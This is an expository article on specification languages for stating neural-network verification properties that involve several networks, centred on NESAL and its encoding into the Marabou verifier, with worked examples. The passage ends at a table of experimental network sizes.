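# Specification languages that let one property refer to several neural networks

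## Why a property may need more than one network

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. The requirement must be stated precisely, and a specification language is a notation for doing this. The programs that search for proofs are called verifiers, or solvers, and most were originally built for statements about a single network. But many requirements involve more than one network, or more than one input to the same network. For example, "if this detector fires on a stop sign, that controller brakes" involves two networks, while "a larger input never gives a smaller output" compares one network's outputs on two inputs. Several research groups have designed languages for such requirements, and version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard text format for verifier queries, also supports them.

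### Networks, properties and queries

A verifier treats a network as a function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ, which takes a vector of m numbers and returns a vector of n numbers. For example, a network that sorts greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels into the ten digits takes a vector of 784 numbers between 0 and 1 and returns ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. The verifier receives the network as a file, usually in the ONNX format, that fixes every weight and therefore f, so how the network was trained doesn't matter at this stage.

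A property is a statement about all inputs in a region. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define it as a pair of sets: the network satisfies the property if every input in the first set has its output in the second. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the same thing with a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output:

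∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

that is, for all x, if P holds of x then Q holds of f(x). Nobody can run a network on infinitely many inputs, so verifiers negate the statement and search for an input that breaks it:

∃x: P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x))

The query is whether any x satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q. A single such counterexample refutes the property. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, specification files in this annual competition for verifiers describe the counterexamples rather than the desired behaviour. A result of "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the property holds, a reversal that confuses newcomers.

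Showing that no counterexample exists is the hard part. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe two main approaches. Deductive verification turns each neuron into a constraint and gives these constraints, together with the negated property, to a constraint solver. Abstract interpretation passes a set of inputs, such as a box, through the network layer by layer and computes a set that contains every possible output. The property holds if that set lies inside the permitted region. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the computed set may contain outputs that the network never produces.

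Local robustness is the standard example of a one-network property. Take an image x̂ that the network classifies correctly. Small changes to x̂ should make only a small difference to the output, which Cordeiro and colleagues write as

∀x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

with small constants ε and δ. The letter f occurs twice here, but x̂ is a known vector, so anyone can run the network on it beforehand and put the resulting numbers in place of f(x̂). One network application remains, meaning one call of a network on one unknown input. For a classifier and a picture of a 7, the query might ask for an x in which each of the 784 pixels lies within 0.01 of its value in x̂, and for which some other digit scores at least as high as 7.

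### From aircraft to stop signs

One network can be enough to state a useful property when its inputs have a clear meaning, as in ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. The ACAS Xu networks advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to the intruder, and scores five possible advisories. One of the original properties requires that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". An engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as intervals on the five inputs.

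Now replace the five measurements with a camera image and the requirement with "brake when a stop sign is visible". The postcondition is still easy. The precondition would have to pick out, in terms of individual pixels, every image that contains a stop sign, at any position, size and angle, in any light. Xie and colleagues point out that somebody who could write that formula would have no need of machine learning, since the formula itself would be a stop-sign detector. Their remedy is to put a second trained network g into the property, where it stands for the concept that logic cannot capture:

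if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

They call g a specification network, and f the network under verification. Because the property relies on g to identify stop signs, a proof covers the images in which g detects one, which may differ from the images that contain one. If g misses a sign, the property does not constrain f on that image. A verifier may also return a patch of noise as a counterexample if g mistakes it for a sign.

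### Five forms of multi-network property

A multi-network property is one whose formula calls two or more networks, or one network more than once. Most examples in the literature take one of five forms.

The stop-sign rule belongs to the form with a detector as antecedent, the "if" part of the formula. With numerical outputs and a threshold at zero it reads

∀x: g(x) > 0 ⇒ f(x) > 0

The property depends entirely on both networks receiving the same x. Xie and colleagues also use a simpler, related rule for digits and traffic signs: if a detector trained for one class accepts an image, a general classifier must assign the image to that class.

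An antecedent can also confine the property to realistic inputs. Most settings of 784 pixels look like static, and a network under verification will never meet them in use. Yet a property over the whole input space covers them all, and Xie and colleagues complain that its counterexamples are often of just this useless kind. Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no exact mathematical definition of the inputs that a network will meet, and that practitioners make do with small regions around the training examples. A trained model of the data offers another way. An autoencoder is a network g that learns to reproduce its own input, and the property becomes

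∀x: d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where d is a distance and P is the original requirement. The idea behind it, which *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) sets out for the variational kind of autoencoder, is that reconstruction is less precise for images unlike the training data. Other models of the data can serve the same end. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a method that uses "environmental models" to concentrate verification on meaningful regions of the input space. For a verifier the autoencoder formula is more demanding than the detector formula, because it relates the input of g to the output of g. If d is the largest difference in any one pixel, an image of 784 pixels gives 1,568 inequalities, an upper and a lower bound for each pixel.

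A third form compares two networks:

∀x ∈ X: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε

Here g may be an older version of f, or a copy with its weights rounded to save memory, and need not stand for any concept. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) mentions equivalence after retraining and after such rounding (quantisation), and also teacher-student pairs, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. To prove that f and g agree, a verifier has to keep track of the fact that both receive the same x. Analysing the networks separately and then comparing the results loses this information. For example, if f and g are identical and their outputs range from 0 to 1, separate bounds show only that the outputs differ by at most 1, although the true difference is zero everywhere.

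Several applications of a single network make up the fourth form. Monotonicity is the plainest case:

∀x, x′: x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

with x ≤ x′ meaning that no coordinate of x exceeds the same coordinate of x′. The competition has examples from database software, where a network estimates how many records a query will return and a larger input should give a larger estimate. Fairness has the same shape: if x and x′ differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex or race, f(x) and f(x′) must be equal. So does global robustness, which drops the fixed image x̂ and requires any two nearby inputs to get similar outputs. In each case a counterexample is a pair, and neither member of the pair is wrong by itself. Properties that relate several runs of a system are called hyperproperties. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) notes that the input alone determines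 each run of a deterministic network, so a statement about two runs of f comes down to a statement about two inputs.

Hyperproperties are easy to get wrong. Boetius and Leue observe that if any two nearby inputs must belong to the same class, then all inputs must, since small steps lead from any point of the input space to any other. A usable definition therefore has to allow small changes in the scores or make an exception near the boundaries between classes. Their formula for monotonicity in input i is also too strict. As printed, it applies whenever coordinate i of the second input is at least as large as coordinate i of the first, whatever the other coordinates are. Two inputs with the same value in coordinate i satisfy this condition in either order, so their outputs must be equal, and the output can depend only on coordinate i. The usual definition compares only inputs that agree in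 all other coordinates.

In the last form one network feeds another:

∀z ∈ Z: Q(f(g(z)))

The inner network g may be an encoder, which compresses its input for f to work on, or a generator, which produces images from a few numbers. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces an image of the view from a car with an obstacle at that distance. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to fall within a small range around the requested distance. In another benchmark, a generator of runway images feeds a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, and in a third, a model that distorts handwritten digits feeds a digit classifier. In all three, the proposers supply the two networks merged into a single ONNX file.

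A generator makes the search space much smaller. The cGAN networks have five inputs, while the images passed from the generator to the discriminator are at least 32 by 32 pixels. Like the autoencoder antecedent, a generator also keeps the search among plausible images. The autoencoder does this by filtering arbitrary images, while the generator limits the search to images it can produce, so any others go unchecked. When the discriminator's estimate is wrong, the counterexample does not show which of the two networks caused the error.

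### A running example

The detector form is small enough to work through by hand if the images shrink to two pixels. Let the inputs be the points x = (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and take these two networks:

- the detector g(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which fires when its output is above 0;
- the controller f(x) = x₁ − 0.2, which brakes when its output is above 0.

The detector is a single neuron with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero. The property is "if g fires, f brakes":

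∀x ∈ [0,1]²: g(x) > 0 ⇒ f(x) > 0

The query is the property's negation, that some x in the square has g(x) > 0 and f(x) ≤ 0. The point x = (0.1, 1) satisfies it, because the detector returns 0.1 and fires while the controller returns −0.1 and does not brake. The detector fires exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 1, and the controller fails to brake exactly when x₁ ≤ 0.2, so the counterexamples fill a triangle with corners at (0, 1), (0.2, 1) and (0.2, 0.8), which covers 2% of the square. A test of 100 random points would miss this triangle about 13% of the time.

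Now change the controller to f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. Whenever g fires,

f(x) = x₁ + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0

and the property holds. The first inequality uses x₁ ≥ 0, so the proof depends on the input region. Outside the square it breaks down: at (−1, 2.5) the detector returns 0.5 and the controller −0.5.

Checking f separately could not have given this result, because the new controller does not brake on every input (at (0, 0) it returns −1). The proof has to use the fact that g fires on the same input. In this small example, the condition x₁ + x₂ > 1 could replace g, but no such formula is available for a real detector.

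### Stating, translating, checking

To get from this hand calculation to an automatic one, a user has to clear three separate hurdles.

To state the property "if g fires, f brakes", a specification language needs names for at least two networks and a way to give both the same input. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network at a time, so it could not express this property directly.

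A specification language may let people write formulas that its compiler cannot convert into queries. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) stresses that a VNN-LIB query may contain only network variables, which stand for the inputs and outputs of the networks. People write specifications in terms of user variables, such as a temperature in degrees that the network receives only after rescaling. The compiler has to eliminate every user variable, and it cannot do this for some formulas.

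A verifier that can load only one network cannot use even a well-formed query that refers to two. Roy and colleagues explain that a verifier may declare that it accepts only single-network queries and still conform to the VNN-LIB 2.0 standard.

People who can't get past one of these obstacles tend to change the problem to avoid it. Ladner and colleagues reproduce an account of this from the team behind the database benchmark. A learned index, which replaces a database's lookup table with neural networks, consists of several networks in a tree, where the first network's prediction decides which network runs next. Verifiers handled that switch badly or not at all. The team therefore trained one larger network to do the whole job and submitted that instead, although a proof about the larger network does not carry over to the tree.

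## The neuro-symbolic assertion language: syntax and meaning

Xie and colleagues changed the notation rather than the network, unlike the database team. Their Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL) lets a formula call as many unmodified networks as the property needs. To their knowledge, this was the first neuro-symbolic approach to formal verification, meaning one that mixes logic with trained networks, though earlier languages complicate that claim. NESAL is small enough to describe here in full.

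### The triple

Every NESAL statement has the form

{ pre(x₁, …, xₗ) }  y₁ ← h₁(x₁) ∧ … ∧ yₗ ← hₗ(xₗ)  { post(x₁, …, xₗ, y₁, …, yₗ) }

The middle part lists the network applications. Each hᵢ is either the network under verification f or one of the specification networks g₁, …, gₖ. The vector xᵢ is its input, and yᵢ stores its output. One network may appear several times. The pre-condition, in the first pair of braces, constrains only the inputs, while the post-condition, in the second pair, may refer to both inputs and outputs. Both are quantifier-free formulas over the real numbers, built from comparisons between arithmetic expressions joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies".

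The triple holds if the formula

(pre ∧ y₁ = h₁(x₁) ∧ … ∧ yₗ = hₗ(xₗ)) → post

is valid, which means true for all values of all its variables. Xie and colleagues call this formula the verification condition. It ranges over the outputs as well as the inputs, but that adds nothing to the claim. Once the inputs have values, only one choice of outputs satisfies the assignments, and any other choice makes the left side false and the implication true. What remains is a claim about inputs: whenever they satisfy the pre-condition, the networks' outputs on them satisfy the post-condition.

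The braces come from Hoare logic, which C. A. R. Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about software. In that logic, {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. NESAL borrows mostly the notation. It has no proof rules like Hoare's, one of which combines a triple about C₁ and a triple about C₂ into a triple about running the two in sequence. NESAL's assignments also have no order, since a plain "and" joins them. An output yᵢ can't serve directly as the input of another network, which matters for properties in which one network feeds another.

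Xie and colleagues assume a single network under verification only to simplify the presentation. The logic treats f and g alike. "If g fires, f brakes" is equivalent to "if f does not brake, g does not fire", which can be read as a requirement on the detector g. A counterexample is an image on which g fires but f does not brake, and a person has to look at it to decide which network is wrong.

### Some properties written out

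For the stop-sign rule, f turns a camera image into one of the commands "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate", and g answers "yes" or "no". Xie and colleagues write

{ x₁ = x₂ }  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  { y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate }

The pre-condition requires both networks to receive the same image. The words in the post-condition are shorthand, because the language defines a network's output as a vector of real numbers. If f returns four scores and g returns two, "y₂ = yes" becomes one inequality between g's two scores, and "y₁ = decelerate" becomes three inequalities, each comparing the score for "decelerate" with the score for another command.

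In the running example x₁ and x₂ already name the two pixels, so let u be the controller's input and v the detector's:

{ u = v ∧ 0 ≤ u₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ u₂ ≤ 1 }  y ← f(u) ∧ z ← g(v)  { z > 0 → y > 0 }

As the hand calculation showed, the first controller violates this triple and the second satisfies it. Without the condition u = v, the second would fail too, because the solver could choose u = (0, 0), where the controller does not brake, and v = (1, 1), where the detector fires. This counterexample gives the controller a black image and the detector a white one, so it does not show a fault in the controller.

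Equality is also the wrong link if the two networks take inputs in different formats. Suppose f takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the detector g takes values from 0 to 255. Under u = v, g receives only images that are almost black on its scale. It will probably never fire, in which case the property holds trivially. The right pre-condition is v = 255u. If g works at half the resolution of f, each pixel of v has to equal the average of four pixels of u. Both conditions are linear equations, which NESAL can express because each application has its own input variable.

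The autoencoder property, which restricts a requirement P to realistic inputs, becomes

{ true }  y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x)  { d(x, y₂) ≤ ε → P(x, y₁) }

Both networks share the input variable x, so no equation is needed to make their inputs equal. The pre-condition is "true", which excludes no inputs. The restriction on x depends on y₂, an output, so the test d(x, y₂) ≤ ε goes in the post-condition, to the left of the arrow. If the autoencoder reproduces x with an error above ε, the implication is true whatever f does, so a counterexample must satisfy the test and violate P.

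A two-pixel example shows how much the result depends on ε. If the two pixels are equal in every training image, an autoencoder can learn to replace both with their average, and its largest error in either pixel is then |u₁ − u₂|/2. Suppose we add the condition that this error is at most ε to the antecedent of the running example and check the faulty first controller again. Every counterexample had u₁ ≤ 0.2 and u₁ + u₂ > 1, so u₂ − u₁ > 0.6 and the error exceeds 0.3. The faulty controller therefore passes for any ε up to 0.3, and counterexamples reappear for any larger ε. Whether it should pass depends on whether images such as (0.1, 1) ever occur in use, which can't be determined from the formula.

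A small error also doesn't prove that an image resembles the training data. If all the training images were bright, with pixels between 0.6 and 1, the averaging autoencoder would still reproduce the black image (0, 0) perfectly. Xie and colleagues claim that any counterexample to the restricted property comes from the underlying data distribution. The extended version of their paper adds the qualification "as captured by the autoencoder", which the conference version omits.

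In their experiments they use a version of this property that is meant to require correct and confident answers on realistic images. The post-condition they print is

(d(x, y₂) ≤ ε ∧ argmax(y₁) = c) → conf > δ

where argmax(y₁) is the class with the highest score and conf measures how far that score stands above the others. The condition argmax(y₁) = c is on the left of the arrow, so the formula requires confidence whenever f answers c and never requires c to be right. A network that labels every 3 as an 8, with high confidence, satisfies it. To demand correctness, a user could add a third network that detects class c, put its "yes" on the left and move argmax(y₁) = c to the right. NESAL allows this, since it sets no limit on the number of specification networks.

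Local robustness needs no specification network at all:

{ d(x̂, x) ≤ ε }  ŷ ← f(x̂) ∧ y ← f(x)  { ŷ = y }

Both applications call f, one of them on the fixed image x̂. The equation ŷ = y makes sense if the outputs are class labels. If they are vectors of scores, it requires identical scores throughout the neighbourhood of x̂, which hardly any useful network satisfies. The user instead has to write that the class f assigns to x̂ also gets the highest score at x. When both inputs are unknown, as in global robustness, the class isn't known beforehand, so "same class" becomes a long formula. Boetius and Leue write that some class must have the highest score in both outputs, which for ten classes gives ten alternatives with 18 comparisons each.

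Monotonicity of a network f is written { x ≤ x′ } y ← f(x) ∧ y′ ← f(x′) { y ≤ y′ }, and agreement of two networks f and g within ε is written { true } y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) { d(y₁, y₂) ≤ ε }.

### Where the notation runs out

The verification condition quantifies universally over every variable, and the formulas in the braces contain no quantifiers of their own. NESAL therefore has no way to write "for every x there is a z". People do need such statements. Before relying on a proof about a generator's images, for example, one would like to know that the generator can come close to every realistic image:

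∀x ∈ X ∃z: d(x, g(z)) ≤ ε

A user who has an encoder e, a network that proposes a z for each x, can write a stronger claim instead, namely that the encoder's own proposal always works:

∀x ∈ X: d(x, g(e(x))) ≤ ε

A proof of this settles the original question, but a counterexample doesn't, because some other z might have worked. Purely existential statements are easier. To show that some image makes the controller brake, the user writes a triple claiming that none does, and any counterexample is such an image.

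The encoder's output has to become the generator's input, and NESAL has no expression g(e(x)). The pre-condition can't link the two networks either, since it may not mention outputs. The link goes into the post-condition:

{ x₁ ∈ X }  y₁ ← e(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  { x₂ = y₁ → d(x₁, y₂) ≤ ε }

The variable x₂ ranges over all possible inputs of g. When x₂ differs from y₁, the implication is true, so the triple constrains only the cases in which g receives what e produced. If "and" replaced the arrow, the post-condition would require x₂ to equal y₁ for every choice of x₂, which is false.

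This detour loses no expressive power. A → (B → C) is equivalent to (A ∧ B) → C, so a condition can move freely between the left side of the verification condition and an antecedent in the post-condition. A user could even replace every pre-condition with "true" and move its content into the post-condition. The division between the two is there to help the reader. The detour does make specifications longer. In the cGAN benchmark, where a generator feeds a discriminator, one vector equation stands for one equation per pixel, or 1,024 equations for a 32-by-32 greyscale image.

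A triple also has a fixed number of network applications. Under the English rule, the car must decelerate as soon as a stop sign appears, but the formula treats each frame separately and does not represent their order. A user could list ten applications of f for ten consecutive frames, but the language cannot express "the car eventually stops" over a drive whose length is not fixed in advance.

Every distance and threshold has to be expressible in arithmetic, which Xie and colleagues state as an assumption on d. In practice, solvers often support less arithmetic than the language allows. Measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel gives linear inequalities, which solvers for ReLU networks handle. Euclidean distance gives a sum of squares, which is a valid formula over the reals, but a solver restricted to linear constraints can't accept it. Similarity as people perceive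 it has no known formula, so the only way to include it would be another specification network that takes both images and returns a score.

Some conditions on nonlinear measures can be rewritten as linear inequalities. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, measure how strongly an image shows a concept by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which involves dividing by the length of the image's vector. Their specifications only compare two such cosines for the same image, so the length cancels and leaves a linear inequality. Similarly, if g ends in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability, the formula can replace "the probability exceeds 0.5" with the equivalent "the score exceeds 0".

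Other omissions make NESAL less convenient to use. It has no types, so a user can mistakenly compare a distance in metres with a pixel value, or equate a vector scaled to 255 with one scaled to 1. It has no functions, so a user can't define "same class" once and reuse it. It has no tensor operations (operations on whole arrays of numbers), so an image is a flat list, and a condition such as "the lower half is black" needs one equation for each pixel in that half. A specification also can't refer to a dataset. Robustness around each of 10,000 test images takes 10,000 triples, which the user presumably generates with an unverified script.

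### What a specification network stands for

Xie and colleagues list three ways to get a specification network. Users can train one themselves. Researchers and companies could publish them in repositories, as they already do with datasets, and the team has started by putting its own networks on GitHub. Regulators could issue them as references for future systems, or a testing body such as Germany's TÜV could supply them with its certification services. The team considers it crucial that users who train their own specification network use a different dataset from the one used for the network under verification. Preferably, the architecture and hyperparameters (training settings) should differ too.

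This advice guards against errors that both networks share. In the extreme case, g is a copy of f that outputs "yes" whenever f decelerates. The stop-sign rule then becomes "if f decelerates, f decelerates", which every controller satisfies, however bad. In a milder case, both networks are trained on the same sunny photographs and fail on signs covered in snow. No counterexample will reveal this failure, because the rule constrains f only when g outputs "yes". Training the networks on different data makes g more likely to detect some of the signs f misses.

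Independence doesn't answer the main objection. Let S be the set of images that contain a stop sign, D the set on which the detector fires, and B the set on which the controller decelerates. The proof shows that D is a subset of B, but the requirement was that S be a subset of B. To get from the proof to the requirement, somebody has to show that S is a subset of D, meaning that the detector never misses a stop sign. That is a statement about S, and the formula used the detector because nobody could define S.

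In the extreme case, the detector g never fires, so D is empty and the rule is vacuously true of every controller. Xie and colleagues suspect that this is why their traffic-sign networks passed one of the tests. Vacuous truth is at least easy to check for, since a solver can determine whether any input makes g fire.

The opposite error, such as firing on a patch of noise, puts images into D that are not in S and makes the rule too strict. One might try to repair this by counting an image as a stop sign only if the detector fires on all nearby images too:

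∀x: (∀x′ near x: g(x′) > 0) → f(x) > 0

The inner "for all" is to the left of an arrow, so it becomes "there is" when moved to the front of the formula. The resulting formula has the pattern that NESAL lacks. NESAL does allow a cruder fix, which is to raise the threshold for g. This shrinks D, removing some of the noise but also some of the real signs.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge the substitution openly. They call specification networks proxies, and they note in a footnote to one of their test properties that a network, rather than the true label, "decides" the class. They come closest to defending the substitution in their advice on training and their proposals for repositories and regulators. Neither version of the paper works out how the detector's errors affect the guarantee.

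Part of the answer is short. Suppose a verifier has proved the rule for all images. Whenever the controller ignores a real sign, the detector must have missed it too, since otherwise the rule would have been broken. For images drawn from actual driving this gives

Pr(sign present, f does not decelerate) ≤ Pr(sign present, g does not fire)

If the detector misses one sign in a hundred, the controller ignores at most one in a hundred. The proof is useful when many controllers share one detector, because the detector needs thorough testing only once, and the bound then applies to every controller proved against it without new labels. For a single controller, anyone with labelled photographs could measure the failures directly. This favours using a detector from the repository or the regulator over one that each user trains at home. The bound is only as good as the test and holds only for images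 like those in it, so testing a detector in Germany gives little evidence of how well it recognises signs in Japan.

A regulator could also close the gap by legally requiring controllers to brake wherever the reference detector fires. "D lies inside B" would then be the whole requirement, and the proof would establish it. Drivers would still encounter signs that the reference misses. Publishing the reference would also encourage manufacturers to train f to imitate g, including its errors, which defeats the purpose of keeping the two separate.

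### Other stand-ins

*Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, both cite the NESAL paper. Other work has looked for alternatives to the detector.

Boetius and Leue also place extra networks around the network under verification, but they build these by hand instead of training them. One network generates the inputs for comparison, and another returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the requirement holds. Both consist of standard parts. For example, the larger of a and b equals max(0, a − b) + b, which takes one ReLU and an addition. Such networks compute their conditions exactly, so the objection about proxies doesn't apply to them. But they can't help with stop signs, because building a network by hand requires a definition of a stop sign, which is missing.

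When a neural network replaces an older algorithm, that algorithm can serve as the reference. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) observe what the older algorithm does and condense similar observations into specifications. They apply the method to video streaming and to congestion control in computer networks. People have studied and used the older algorithms in these areas for years, unlike a newly trained detector. Image recognition has no comparable older algorithm to use as the reference.

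Two further approaches change how the input region is described. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) criticises the usual practice of certifying small neighbourhoods around labelled examples, comparing it to overfitting, and instead defines regions by the network's own activation patterns. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) considers a driving rule similar to the stop-sign rule, that the controller should turn right if the image indicates a right turn. The verified network takes its input from a learned latent space, a compressed description of images with only a few dimensions, so bounds on a few numbers can replace conditions on pixels. Both approaches still rely on something learned to connect the formula to the concept.

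Mangal and colleagues, who don't cite NESAL, check the stand-in most thoroughly. Their language, Conspec, has a predicate for "the image shows concept a more strongly than concept b". The strengths come from a separate map, which they take from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They state that a proof is sound only relative to this map. To test the map, they used annotated photographs in ten classes to derive 522 comparisons that ought to hold, such as that trucks show "wheels" more strongly than "wings". They measured how often each comparison held on test images of its class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for comparisons involving "text". They then tried to verify only comparisons that held on over 95% of the training images. Xie and colleagues report no such test of their detectors, though NESAL doesn't prevent one.

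They too regard an exact definition of realistic inputs as an unsolved problem, and instead use boxes around the internal vectors that the network computes for known images. They found that many comparisons failed even within these boxes, often because the boxes still included noise, and that the properties held only in small regions.

Analysing CLIP's image encoder together with the network under verification would make the verification problem very large. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by training a linear map (plus a constant) from the internal vectors of the network under verification, a ResNet18 classifier, to those of CLIP. The concept detector then runs on the classifier's mapped internal vectors. Xie and colleagues recommend running the detector on the image itself, and an example in the paper by Mangal and colleagues illustrates why. The classifier mistook a plane in a photograph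 for a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly, but when its classification step was given the classifier's internal vector through the linear map, it also output "ship".

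## Checking assertion-language properties with a modified Marabou

To check a NESAL property, Xie and colleagues rewrite the whole verification condition, including the networks, as constraints on real numbers. They then pass these to Marabou, an existing deductive verifier. They rewrite the networks one neuron at a time, and the running example is small enough to show in full.

### One variable per neuron

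Every neuron i gets a variable Xᵢ for its output. For the input neurons, these variables simply hold the input. Each other neuron adds a constraint: its variable must equal its activation function applied to the weighted sum of the neurons that feed it. For a ReLU neuron, the weighted sum gets an auxiliary variable Yᵢ, and the constraint is

Yᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢXⱼ  ∧  (Yᵢ ≤ 0 → Xᵢ = 0)  ∧  (Yᵢ > 0 → Xᵢ = Yᵢ)

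where wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. Xie and colleagues leave out biases, the constants that neurons usually add to the sum, because the activation function can absorb them.

The detector g(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is one neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. As before, let v be its input and z its output, and let s be the weighted sum with the bias included. The constraint becomes

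s = v₁ + v₂ − 1  ∧  (s ≤ 0 → z = 0)  ∧  (s > 0 → z = s)

At v = (0.1, 1), the equation gives s = 0.1 and the second implication then gives z = 0.1, so no other values satisfy the constraint. Likewise, once any network's inputs are fixed, its constraints allow exactly one value for every other variable, the value the network computes. Xie and colleagues state this as a lemma, which can be proved layer by layer. The conjunction of all the neuron constraints of f, which they write φ_f, can therefore replace the assignment y ← f(x).

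With two networks, the verification condition is now (pre ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g) → post. It is valid if its negation has no solution, and the negation is

pre ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ ¬post

For the running example with its first controller, the full query asks for numbers that satisfy all of the following:

- the pre-condition: u₁ = v₁, u₂ = v₂, and both u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1;
- the controller: y = u₁ − 0.2;
- the detector: the constraint on s and z above;
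- the negated post-condition: z > 0 and y ≤ 0.

Everything here is linear except the ReLU, which a solver can handle by considering two cases. If s ≤ 0, then z = 0, which contradicts z > 0. If s > 0, then z = s, and only linear constraints remain. One solution is u = v = (0.1, 1), the counterexample found by hand earlier. For the second controller, the equation for y changes to y = 2u₁ + u₂ − 1. The first case fails as before. In the second, as in the hand calculation, y ≥ s > 0, which contradicts y ≤ 0. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds.

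The number of constraints grows in proportion to network size, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Two networks with 30 ReLUs each have 2⁶⁰ combinations of cases, about a billion billion. Solvers avoid most of them by computing bounds first. In the example, z > 0 rules out the case s ≤ 0, so no search is needed.

Theorem 1 in the extended version contains a misprint. It states that f satisfies the property if and only if the negated condition is satisfiable, but the last word should be "unsatisfiable". The same sentence correctly adds in brackets that the condition itself is valid, and the paper's background section also states the relationship correctly. Taken literally, the theorem would accept the faulty first controller and reject the safe second one. Just before the theorem, another sentence derives counterexamples from a solution of the condition instead of a solution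 of its negation. The conference version omits the theorem.

### Why the solver can ignore which network is which

The finished query does not record that s and z belong to the detector and y to the controller. The solver searches for seven numbers that satisfy a list of constraints, and it would do the same if all seven came from one network. The distinction between the network under verification and the specification network matters only to the person reading the result.

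The constraints must be of a kind that the solver accepts. If every activation is a ReLU and the pre- and post-conditions are linear, the query belongs to linear real arithmetic, for which general-purpose solvers such as Z3 have complete decision procedures. Marabou and similar specialised solvers have the ReLU constraint built in but cannot handle its negation, "X is not the ReLU of Y". Xie and colleagues point out that this negation never arises, because negating the verification condition negates only the post-condition and leaves the network constraints unchanged.

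A property that calls one network twice needs two copies of that network's constraints. Xie and colleagues describe the general case with one formula per network, but taken literally, this would not work for monotonicity. With a single set of variables for f, the inputs x and x′ would have to be equal, so f(x) ≤ f(x′) would hold for any network. With two sets, the solver in effect handles two networks with the same weights.

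### The changes to Marabou

The resulting prototype, the Neuro-Symbolic Verifier (NSV), is written in Python. The standard Marabou of the time did not accept queries about several networks, so Xie and colleagues made three changes:

- they extended its input language to accept several networks and a NESAL property;
- they added bookkeeping that records which variables and constraints belong to which network;
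- they extended its reports to include counterexamples that consist of inputs to several networks.

Marabou numbers its variables consecutively from 0 (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). In the running example, suppose the controller's variables u₁, u₂ and y get the numbers 0 to 2, and the detector's v₁, v₂, s and z get 3 to 6. The solver then returns a list of values such as 0.1, 1, −0.1, 0.1, 1, 0.1, 0.1. Using the record of which network and variable each number belongs to, NSV can report that on the image (0.1, 1) the detector returns 0.1 and the controller −0.1.

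The core of Marabou needed no substantial changes, which Xie and colleagues take as evidence that others can easily adopt their approach. Wu and colleagues describe a later release that already allows a single query to encode several networks.

### Digits and traffic signs

In 2022 Xie and colleagues tested NSV on two sets of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains 43 kinds of traffic sign, of which they used the first ten. They checked three properties:

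- P1: if a detector g trained for class c fires, the classifier f must answer c.
- P2: if an autoencoder g reproduces the image with an error of at most ε in every pixel, and f answers c, then the confidence of f must exceed δ.
- P3: the scores of two networks f and g must differ by at most ε.

All the networks were small. The table gives their inputs, hidden layers and outputs, where 3×10 means three hidden layers of ten neurons each.

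| Property and dataset | Network under verification | Specification network | Hidden neurons in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, MNIST | 784, 3×10, 10 | 784, 3×10, 2 | 60 |
| P2, MNIST | 196, 1×10, 10 | 196, 1×10, 196 | 20 |
| P3, MNIST | 784, 3×20, 10 | 784, 3×20, 10 | 120 |
| P1, GTSRB | 256, 3×12, 43 | 256, 3×5, 2 | 51 |
| P2, GTSRB | 256, 1×10, 43 | 256, 1×10, 256 | 20 |
| P3, GTSRB | 256, 3×35, 43 | 256, 3×35, 43 | 210 |

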